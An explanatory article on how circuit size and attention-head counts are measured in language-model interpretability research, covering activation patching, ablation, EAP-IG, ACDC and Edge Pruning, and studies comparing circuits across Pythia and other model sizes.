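# How circuit size and attention-head count scale with language model size

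## Circuits, patching and the ways to count heads

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain these predictions by studying the network's internal parts. One of its central ideas is the circuit, the small part of a model that carries out a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers mostly describe circuits as sets of attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. A small model has about a hundred heads, and a larger one can have more than a thousand.

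The best-understood circuits come from small models. If a behaviour that takes twenty heads in a small model also takes about twenty in a large one, the same methods have a fair chance of explaining large models, but they may not if it takes hundreds. The answer depends on what researchers count and how, so this section explains the counting methods first.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Every component of the model takes its input from this sum and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one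 score, or logit, for every possible next token, and then turns those scores into probabilities.

Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including that one, and the match between query and key sets how much attention each position gets. The head then combines the value vectors from the positions it attends to and writes the result into the residual stream. In many newer models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. The MLP is a feed-forward block that transforms the information at each position separately.

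The heads in an attention layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added to the residual stream. If x is the stream entering the layer and h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on are the heads' outputs, the stream leaving the layer is x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … Because each head contributes a separate term, a researcher can change one head's output without changing the others in that layer, so it makes sense to ask how many heads a behaviour needs.

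Some heads have a recognisable function. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If "Anna Karlsson" has already appeared, the head raises the score of "Karlsson" after the next "Anna". Researchers label heads by layer and number, both starting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. To compare models of different depths, they use fractional depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 9 of a 12-layer model has a fractional depth of 0.75.

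### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit, found in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads (12 layers of 12). The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The main metric was the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

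A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads for each step. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal into the residual stream that the name has occurred before. Induction heads produce the same signal using the output of previous token heads, which copy information from each token to the next. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to John. They attend to Mary instead and copy her name to the output.

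The circuit also includes two negative name movers, which push against the right answer. The researchers speculate that these may limit the penalty for confident mistakes. Eight backup name movers take over supplying the name when the regular ones are disabled. The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When Wang and colleagues neutralised every head outside it, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance, a share called its faithfulness. The count of 26 leaves out the MLPs, which they kept running. The task needs these too, since the model could not do it with all MLPs after the first layer disabled.

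Even for this one model and task, 26 is not the only defensible head count. Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit, 13 heads by their description, which left out the backup and negative heads and kept only the main members of the other classes. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's. The argument for the larger circuit is that it does better on a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to keep behaving alike when the same heads are disabled in both. The naive circuit failed when whole classes of heads were knocked out, while the 26-head circuit passed. But the 26-head circuit failed a harder test, in which a search for the most damaging subsets of heads found some that made the circuit and model differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The true total could therefore be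 higher than 26.

### Activation patching, step by step

The basic tool for finding such heads is activation patching: replacing a component's activation (its output) in one run of the model with its activation from another run, and measuring what happens to the prediction. It takes two prompts that differ in one relevant detail. For IOI the clean prompt can be the sentence above and the corrupted prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs. With invented numbers, and with the logit difference always taken as Mary minus John, it goes like this:

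1. Clean run. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores the output of every head. The logit difference is 4.
2. Corrupted run. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt. The model now prefers John, and the logit difference is −2.
3. Patched run. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one head's output with the stored clean version. Everything downstream of that head recomputes. The logit difference is 2.5.

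The normalised recovery is the part of the gap that the patch closed:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Repeating the third run for every head ranks the heads by recovery, and the k highest are the top-k heads.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a patch can raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model, which weakens the wrong answer. In the example, a patch that left the model favoring neither name would bring the logit difference to 0, a recovery of 2/6, or 0.33, without carrying any information about Mary. The paper advises checking the logits of the two answers separately.

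Patching also finds only heads whose output differs between the two prompts. A head that detects that the text is English, or that a name should come next, produces nearly the same output in both runs and scores near zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. Changing all the names in the corrupted prompt reveals more of the relevant heads than swapping two names. The choice of prompt pair therefore affects how many heads a study can find.

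Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter for IOI in GPT-2 small. They patched one head at a time and called a head "detected" if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average effect. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping a name and measured the probability of the right answer, they detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. When they instead added random noise to the name's vector, they detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads. Every head they detected belonged to the 2022 circuit, but a count from either sweep would have been far too low.

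### Ablation, path patching and attribution patching

Ablation means disabling a component and checking whether the behaviour persists. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces a head's output with something uninformative. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a set of other sentences, and resample ablation with the head's output on one corrupted prompt. Resample ablation is therefore activation patching in the opposite direction.

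These replacements remove different information. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and objected that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may depend on a head's usual average output. They used mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the information that a name should come next. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) write in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits those who take that decision as given.

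An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, so it cannot show whether a head acts on the output directly or through another head. Path patching restricts the effect to a chosen connection. To test whether head 9.9 acts directly on the output, the researcher feeds its altered output only into the final scores (through the residual stream and the MLPs) and holds all other heads at their original values. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They found the three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, by patching paths to the output, then the four S-inhibition heads by patching paths to the name movers' queries, and so on towards the start of the model. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the full circuit required both path patching and considerable manual inspection.

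All of this costs computing time, because every patch needs its own run. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes the method: run the model once on each prompt, then compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference would change if each number inside the corrupted run changed slightly. The estimated effect of patching a head is

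(clean output − corrupted output) × gradient, summed over all the numbers in the output.

Suppose a head's output consisted of two numbers, that the patch would change them by 0.5 and −1, and that the gradients were 3 and −2. The estimated effect is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, against a true effect of 4.5 in the example above, so the estimated recovery is 0.58 instead of 0.75. The estimate is off because the method treats the model as linear around the corrupted run, and it isn't. But the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects of all components. For the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000. A refinement, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores every connection in a model to find a circuit.

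### Which heads are enough, and which cannot be spared

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, or noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric.

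Suppose two heads, A and B, both copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and either alone keeps the logit difference at 4. With neither working, it is −2. In the corrupted run, restoring either head alone brings the logit difference to 4, so each head is sufficient. In the clean run, corrupting either head alone changes nothing because the other still works, so neither head is necessary. The logit difference drops to −2 only when both are corrupted.

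Three researchers can measure this circuit correctly and report different numbers of heads. The first looks for the smallest set of heads that can do the task and reports one. The second disables heads one at a time, lists those that matter, and reports none. The third keeps disabling heads until the task fails and reports two.

If the task instead needs heads A and B together, restoring either one alone does not recover the behaviour, while corrupting either one breaks it. Noising therefore finds both heads, and denoising finds neither.

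Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalised this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, which treats a circuit as a combination of OR gates (any one input suffices), AND gates (every input is required) and ADDER gates (each input contributes its part). The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour needs all the connections into AND and ADDER gates but only one into each OR gate. The smallest set of connections whose removal destroys the behaviour needs all those into OR and ADDER gates but only one into each AND gate. Two studies of one model can therefore report circuits of different sizes, each complete by its own standard.

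Chen and colleagues tested the idea on IOI in GPT-2 small. Removing one connection into an OR gate had little effect on the output, while removing one connection into an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. Almost all the connections into an OR gate came from heads with the same function, as expected of spare copies. Which copies a search keeps is partly accidental. In one popular method it depends on the order in which the search visits the connections, and in another it depends on the random starting values.

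*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this situation circuit non-uniqueness and defines a strong form of it, in which two circuits reproduce the same behaviour but share few connections. The behaviour then has no single circuit size, only a smallest size for a given standard. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says researchers should take a successful patch as evidence that a set of components can control the behaviour, not that the set is unique or necessary.

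Sufficiency tests can also give small counts because they can find the last component in a chain and miss the earlier ones it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" one position forward, and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean output already contains the head's contribution. Noising identifies the head as well.

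Studies of scale use measures of either sufficiency or necessity. Faithfulness measures sufficiency, or how much of the behaviour a set of heads keeps on its own. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) uses a necessity measure called heads-to-80%, the number of heads that must be ablated, most important first, to destroy 80% of task performance. In the example where A or B suffices, heads-to-80% is two, while the smallest faithful circuit has one head. Real models also contain spare heads, such as the backup name movers. When other components partially compensate for an ablation, the effect is called self-repair.

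### Units, cut-offs and measures

Circuit sizes come in several units. The plainest is the head. Some studies count nodes, which usually means heads and MLPs together. Others count head-position pairs, treating a head at the second "John" and the same head at the last word as separate items. This unit makes circuits look very sparse. Wang and colleagues described their 26 heads as 1.1% of all head-position pairs, while 26 of 144 heads is 18%. (In a sentence of 16 tokens, 144 heads make 2,304 pairs, and 26 of those is 1.1%.)

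Automatic methods mostly count edges, the connections between components. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the usual construction. Because the residual stream is a sum, it can be split into separate edges from each component to every later one. To test a circuit, the researcher lets its edges carry values from the current run and fixes all other edges at their values for the corrupted prompt. The number of edges grows much faster than the number of heads. GPT-2 small has 9,504 edges from heads to heads in later layers. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 507,904 such edges, 53 times as many, but only about 7 times as many heads. A share of edges in one study cannot be compared with a share of heads in another.

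Even with the unit settled, the number of heads depends on where the ranking is cut off. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) scored heads for induction behaviour in several models of about a billion parameters, then ablated every head above a cut-off. In Pythia-1B, an open research model, a strict cut-off selected 3 heads, and removing them eliminated 94% of the behaviour. A looser cut-off selected 6 heads and eliminated 99%. Eliminating the behaviour entirely took 11 heads. Some circuits do have a clear boundary. In OLMoE 1B-7B, two different cut-offs selected the same 4 heads, and removing them eliminated the behaviour.

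Other circuits have a long tail of components with small effects. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), moving to the next cut-off up or down changed circuit size by a factor of about two to three, while the study's performance score moved by at most 5.5 percentage points. The study's conclusions therefore did not depend on the exact threshold, but a twofold difference in circuit size between a small model and a large one could come from the threshold alone.

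Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a curve of circuit size against performance recovered. They consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. A single reported size is one point on that curve, so circuit sizes in two models are comparable only at the same level of performance.

The head count also depends on how performance is measured. Logit differences change smoothly, and a head that adds 1 to the difference does so more or less regardless of what the other heads do. Changes in probability depend more on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy is coarser still, and using it can identify the one head that makes the answer correct but miss the many that brought it close. Heads that work against the right answer are a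 problem for most measures, because leaving them out makes a circuit score better than the full model.

Then there is the manner of ablation. Miller and colleagues list six choices that together fix a test:

- the level of detail (layers, heads or single neurons);
- whether to alter whole components or single edges;
- the replacement value;
- the token positions;
- the direction, destroying the signal or restoring it;
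- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

No two of the seven earlier works compared had made the same methodological choices. Re-testing the IOI circuit showed that its 87% score depended on one particular combination of these choices. Altering edges instead of whole heads, at the positions the circuit specifies, raised the typical score well above 100%, and other combinations produced scores below zero. Even under a fixed method, scores varied widely from sentence to sentence.

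This affects circuit size because researchers commonly enlarge a circuit until it reaches a target faithfulness, so a method that gives higher scores yields a smaller circuit. Miller and colleagues also give a case where the correct circuit itself depends on the ablation method. In a tiny transformer whose program they knew exactly, one edge carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which erases that information, but not under resample ablation, where the replacement contains the same information.

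### Counts, shares and head totals

Two studies that agree on all of this can still describe the same data differently. Suppose a circuit has 8 heads in a small model with 144 and 20 heads in a large model with 1,024. The count rises by a factor of 2.5 while the share falls from 5.6% to 2.0%, so one study could correctly report that circuits grow with scale and the other that they become sparser. The count is the relevant figure for someone who has to inspect the heads one by one, while the share shows how concentrated the behaviour is within the model.

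Some selection rules fix the number or share of heads in advance. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared two types of head across 12 models and took the top 2% of heads in each model as the representative set for each type. This is a reasonable way to choose heads for an experiment, but it gives about 3 heads in GPT-2 small and about 20 in a model with 1,024, regardless of how the models work. A fixed top-k rule keeps the count constant, so the share falls as the total number of heads rises. Neither a count nor a share set this way is evidence about how circuits scale. Any such evidence would come from how performance changes when the selected heads are restored or removed.

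The totals themselves do not follow model size in any simple way. Yin and Steinhardt list them for the models they studied, which include several of those that appear most often in circuit research:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads in total | Numbers per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 12 | 144 | 64 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 24 | 384 | 64 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 36 | 720 | 64 |
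| GPT-2 XL | 1.6B | 48 | 1,200 | 64 |
| Pythia-70M | 70M | 6 | 48 | 64 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 12 | 144 | 64 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 24 | 384 | 64 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B | 16 | 128 | 256 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 24 | 384 | 128 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 32 | 1,024 | 80 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 32 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7B | 32 | 1,024 | 128 |

Pythia-1B is larger than Pythia-410M but has a third as many attention heads (128 rather than 384), because its designers gave it fewer layers and made each head four times as wide. A circuit of 8 heads would make up 2.1% of the heads in the smaller model and 6.3% in the larger one, so a plot of this share against parameters would show a jump unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Comparing the raw number of heads in each circuit can also mislead, since one wide head may do work that takes several narrow ones in another model.

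In the Pythia family, the 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads, as do the 2.8B and 6.9B models. Comparing models within each pair avoids part of the problem, because the number of heads in a circuit and their share of the model's heads must move together, and a difference in circuit size cannot come from the number of heads available. The larger model's heads are still wider, however.

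## Circuits found automatically across models of one family

Finding the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small took a great deal of manual inspection. Repeating that work for every model in a family would be very slow, so researchers comparing model sizes use automatic searches. Two such comparisons use Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Because the models share data and a training setup, differences between their circuits are easier to attribute to size or shape.

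### How EAP-IG finds a circuit

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits in the Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG, which works in three steps:

1. Score every edge. The method estimates how much the model's loss on the task would change if the edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt instead of the clean one.
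2. Add edges in order of absolute score. An edge that pushes strongly towards the wrong answer ranks as high as one that pushes equally strongly towards the right answer.
3. Find the smallest circuit that is faithful enough. Tigges and colleagues required it to keep at least 80% of the full model's performance. They looked for the smallest such circuit by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible sizes. The range initially ran from 1 edge to 5% of the model's edges.

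"IG" stands for integrated gradients, which corrects a weakness of ordinary attribution patching. The gradient at a single point can be close to zero even when replacing the value would change the output a lot. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Suppose an edge's value changes by 2, and the gradient is 0 at the start, 0.5 halfway and 1 at the end. The starting gradient alone gives an estimate of 0, while the average gradient of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 2 = 1.

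EAP-IG needs the same number of passes through a model whatever its size, so Tigges and colleagues could run it on all 154 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of each model they studied. They left out the 6.9B and 12B models because these required too much compute.

Binary search finds the minimum circuit size only if performance rises steadily as edges are added, and edges that favor the wrong answer can break that pattern. The upper limit of the starting range, 5% of the model's edges, also depends on the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* counts 1,324 edges in Pythia-70M and 80,581 in Pythia-1.4B, so the limit is 66 edges for the smaller model and 4,029 for the larger. If the circuits of small models reached this limit, the limit itself would make circuit size rise with model size.

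### Circuit size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

- IOI, with 70 prompts.
- Greater-than, with 200 prompts. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32.
- Subject-verb agreement, with 200 prompts. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is".
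- Gendered pronoun, with 70 prompts. After "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", the model should prefer "he" to "she".

All the models except the smallest ended training at about the same performance on each task, so keeping 80% of that performance means roughly the same thing in each model. Tigges and colleagues counted the nodes in every circuit, averaged the counts over each model's checkpoints, and correlated the averages with model size. The correlation was positive for all four tasks.

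They do not give the number of models behind these correlations, but Pythia has six sizes in this range. With six models, the correlations have the following p-values, where p is the probability of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if model size and circuit size were unrelated:

| Task | Correlation (r) | p with six models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| IOI | 0.72 | 0.11 |
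| Subject-verb agreement | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Only the greater-than result would be statistically significant at the 5% level. For IOI, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97, which includes both no relationship and a nearly perfect one. The 2.8B model also strongly influences the results because it accounts for 63% of the variation in size among the six models. The four tasks provide less confirmation than four separate experiments would because they all use the same models.

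A correlation also doesn't measure how much the circuits grow. Circuits that grew from 20 nodes to 22 could produce the same r as circuits that grew from 20 to 200. Tigges and colleagues show the node counts only as curves. For IOI, the highest curve is Pythia-2.8B and the lowest is Pythia-70M, which never learns the task and was excluded from their analysis of the IOI algorithm for that reason. The other models' early checkpoints also come from before they learned the task, but these matter less because they make up only around a tenth of the checkpoints.

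The main difficulty is that larger models have more nodes to choose from. The six models have 54, 156, 408, 144, 408 and 1,056 nodes, counting every head and every MLP. These totals correlate with parameter count at r = 0.90. A search that picked a random tenth of the nodes in each model would therefore match the strongest correlation in the table.

The nodes also include MLPs, and deeper models have more of those, so a circuit can grow without gaining heads. A circuit that always contained exactly 20 heads plus every MLP in the model would grow from 26 nodes in Pythia-70M to 52 in Pythia-2.8B. Its size would correlate with model size at r = 0.83, which is higher than the figure for three of the four tasks. Tigges and colleagues describe the agreement and pronoun circuits as consisting mainly of MLPs, so for those two tasks the node count is a poor guide to the number of attention heads.

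### The same algorithm with different heads

The evidence that larger Pythia models solve IOI in the same way as small ones is better. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output in five models, from 160M to 2.8B. At each step they measured how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected type:

- Name movers and copy suppression heads, as a share of all heads' direct effect on the logit difference. A copy suppression head attends to earlier words and lowers their scores if the model is already predicting them.
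- S-inhibition heads, as a share of all heads' effect on the name movers.
- Induction and duplicate token heads, as a share of all heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads.

The first score was above 70%, and the other two were generally above 50%. After the circuit formed, all three stayed roughly level for the rest of training. If larger models had switched to a different method, unfamiliar heads would have produced part of the effect and the scores would have dropped.

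The third score is the weakest evidence of the three because the tests for what counts as an expected head were fairly lenient. A name mover needed a copy score above 10%, meaning that the name it attends to is among its five most favored outputs in more than 10% of cases. Induction and duplicate token heads needed only an above-average score for the relevant attention pattern, plus a manual check.

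In GPT-2 small, copy suppression heads work against the right answer in IOI, but in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the repeated name. Tigges and colleagues report that, as the one exception within the Pythia family, the circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate token heads. However, they also list duplicate token heads in their description of that circuit.

The individual heads change much more than the algorithm. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the model's main successor head, a type that raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". Towards the end of training, it lost this behavior as head 11.0 began to show more of it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may contribute to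 this stability, but they did not test this.

To measure stability, they compared each checkpoint's circuit with the earlier ones by Jaccard similarity (the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either) and averaged the results, giving recent checkpoints more weight. Circuits in larger models were generally more stable, while those in the 70M and 160M models fluctuated most. Some circuits still changed considerably late in training, especially for the pronoun task. Circuit size held steady in some cases and varied widely in others, with no clear pattern by model or task. A circuit size measured only at the end of training could therefore have been quite different a few checkpoints earlier.

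Model size had little effect on when the components appeared. Name movers formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, and the 6.9B and 12B models learned IOI at about the same pace as the 160M model.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that larger models need more heads of the same kind for each role, rather than more specialised heads. The path-patching scores are equally consistent with this conclusion and its opposite, because a score of 70% can come from two name movers or from twenty. Testing the claim requires a count of the heads in each role at each model size, but the published totals combine all the roles and include the MLPs. Removing heads one after another until IOI fails, as a later study did in Pythia, is a more direct test.

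### Counting edges with a different search

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives circuit sizes for five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B. The main task is literal sequence copying. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five words again, then has to produce the target. A smaller experiment covers subject-verb agreement.

The search method was ACDC, which starts from the full model and tests edges one at a time. It removes an edge if corrupting it changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold. The change is measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. ACDC patches each edge it tests, so it is slower than EAP-IG but doesn't rely on a gradient estimate.

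The researchers chose a threshold for each model by weighing circuit size against faithfulness. The copying circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in every model above 70M. In the table, the edge counts for copying come from multiplying the reported share by the number of edges in the model:

| Model | Edges in the model | Copying circuit, share | Copying circuit, edges | Agreement circuit, edges |
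|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | about 410 | 30 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | about 1,410 | 99 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | about 3,550 | 133 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | about 910 | 151 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | about 2,260 | 386 |

The agreement circuits grow with each increase in model size, but the copying circuits do not, and the largest copying circuit is in the 410M model. The study describes the copying circuits as becoming sparser with scale. This is mostly true of the share of the model's components they use, but not of the number of components.

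The 410M and 1.4B models are the best comparison because they have the same number of edges. The agreement circuit is almost three times as large in the 1.4B model, while the copying circuit is about a third smaller.

Differences in threshold may explain the disagreement. For copying, the 410M model's threshold was one step stricter than the 1.4B model's, and one step changes circuit size by a factor of about two to three. At the larger model's threshold, the 410M circuit would probably have had between 1,200 and 1,800 edges, which is fewer than 2,260. The 160M and 1.4B models had the same threshold, and between them the copying circuit grew by a factor of 1.6 while the number of edges in the full model grew by a factor of 7. The 1.4B circuit was also less faithful, so matching the two on faithfulness would probably widen the gap in circuit size. These comparisons suggest that circuits gain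 edges as models grow, but much more slowly than the full models do. This estimate is rough because it rests on a few models and a threshold rule that left faithfulness unequal.

The study also compared its ACDC circuits with circuits found by EAP-IG. At the same size as the ACDC circuits, the EAP-IG circuits kept little of the copying ability in models above 70M. The researchers then enlarged the EAP-IG circuits until they kept at least half of the model's accuracy. This took 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC in the 70M model, 2 times in the 160M, 3 times in the 410M and 1B, and 5 times in the 1.4B. EAP-IG therefore included more unnecessary edges as the models grew. If the same thing happened in the four tasks of Tigges and colleagues, their node counts would have grown with model size even if the smallest sufficient circuit had not. The effect was probably milder there, because their metrics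 compare only the right and wrong answers, while copying accuracy requires the right word to outrank every other word in the vocabulary.

### Different inputs, different circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mainly tests how far a circuit depends on the inputs used to find it. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data and built copying prompts from each band, plus a control set with words drawn in proportion to their frequency. Only the words differed between these five conditions. For each model and condition, they ran the search separately on three newly drawn sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

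The inputs changed both the size and the contents of the circuits. In every model above 70M parameters, rare words gave larger circuits than common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits kept 3.2% of the edges for the rarest band of words and 2.5% for the most common. This pattern did not appear on the agreement task.

Circuits from different bands shared only slightly fewer edges than circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.366 for two circuits from different bands and 0.385 for two from the same band. Much of the variation came from repeating the search. Overlap was lower in the larger models. In Pythia-70M, 68–73% of edges appeared in all three searches within a band, compared with 21–27% in Pythia-1.4B.

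These differences had almost no effect on performance. A circuit found with one set of prompts did about as well on another set from the same band, with an accuracy ratio between 0.990 and 1.017. To test whether edges found in only one condition helped that condition specifically, the researchers added them to the core of edges common to all five conditions and compared the gain on that condition with the gain on the others. The average gain on the other conditions was 97% as large in Pythia-1.4B and 81% as large in Pythia-70M. The extra edges were general-purpose connections that the search happened to keep in one condition and drop in another.

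Two measures in the study change with model size in a way that bears on how many parts a behavior uses:

| Model | Circuit edges common to all five conditions | Share of circuit accuracy those edges keep alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 73.7% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 50.7% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 36.4% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 38.9% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27.2% | 14% |

In the larger models, a smaller part of the circuit is common to all five conditions, and that part does less on its own. But for models of 160M parameters and above, the edges that appear in at least three of the conditions close at least 99% of the performance gap between this common core and the full circuit. The researchers attribute the shrinking core to growing redundancy, saying that a larger model has more routes that can do the same job, so each search keeps a different selection of them. This gives some support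 to the idea that roles spread over more components in larger models, though the result concerns edges, not heads.

The heads were more consistent than the edges. In Pythia-1.4B, 25 heads attended from the final position to the answer, as induction heads should, and all 25 belonged to the common core. The edges that appeared in only one condition disproportionately involved heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. Counting heads may therefore give more consistent results than counting edges.

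Most circuit studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component they select, which may make their results look better. Keeping all outgoing connections, rather than only the selected edges, raised the common core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. A few heads can therefore look sufficient in a large model when all their outgoing connections are kept, even if the selected edges alone are far from enough.

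In the interchange experiment, the researchers ran each model on two copying prompts with different target words and replaced the first prompt's residual stream at the final position with the second's. They counted how often the model then produced the second prompt's target. At the most effective layer, this happened at least 94% of the time in every model above 70M, and the rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between prompts from the same band and prompts from different bands. In Pythia-70M the rate was only 47%, but that model often fails at the task even without the replacement.

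This result shows that the models represent the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence that they compute the answer in the same way. In several models the transplant worked best at the last layer, where the residual stream already contains the answer, so it would work there even if different heads had produced the answer.

The researchers also checked that their methods could detect two separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, the circuits overlapped little, and adding the components specific to one rule did not help with the other. The methods found no separate mechanisms for rare and common words, and these results suggest they would have detected them if they existed.

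The study acknowledges that five models are too few to separate the effect of size from everything else that varies with it. Pythia-1B and Pythia-160M, which have about the same number of edges, behaved similarly in many of the tests despite a sixfold difference in parameters.

### Edge Pruning at 13 billion parameters

ACDC becomes impractical in much larger models because it has to test every edge. In 2024, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, proposed learning which edges to keep. Edge Pruning leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1. With the mask at 1, the edge carries its clean value y, and at 0 it carries its corrupted value ỹ. In between, it carries a mixture:

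value carried = mask × y + (1 − mask) × ỹ

Each component receives the sum of these values over its incoming edges. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones, while a penalty pushes the number of active edges down towards a target. After training, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 form the circuit. Because the masks change together, the method can account for edges that matter only when another is present, unlike methods that score each edge separately.

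On IOI in GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning found a circuit that was as faithful as ACDC's with 2.65 times fewer edges. The search method can therefore account for much of an automatically found circuit's size. Runs with different random starting values gave circuits of nearly the same size and faithfulness, but any two typically shared only half to two-thirds of their combined edges.

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code that is over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They found one circuit for prompts that give an instruction and another for prompts that give three solved examples:

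| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.5% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.25% |

Each circuit contains less than 0.04% of the model's edges and comes within 3 percentage points of the full model on its own type of prompt. Circuit size still depends on how the prompt is worded, since the examples circuit is 41% larger than the instruction circuit for the same task.

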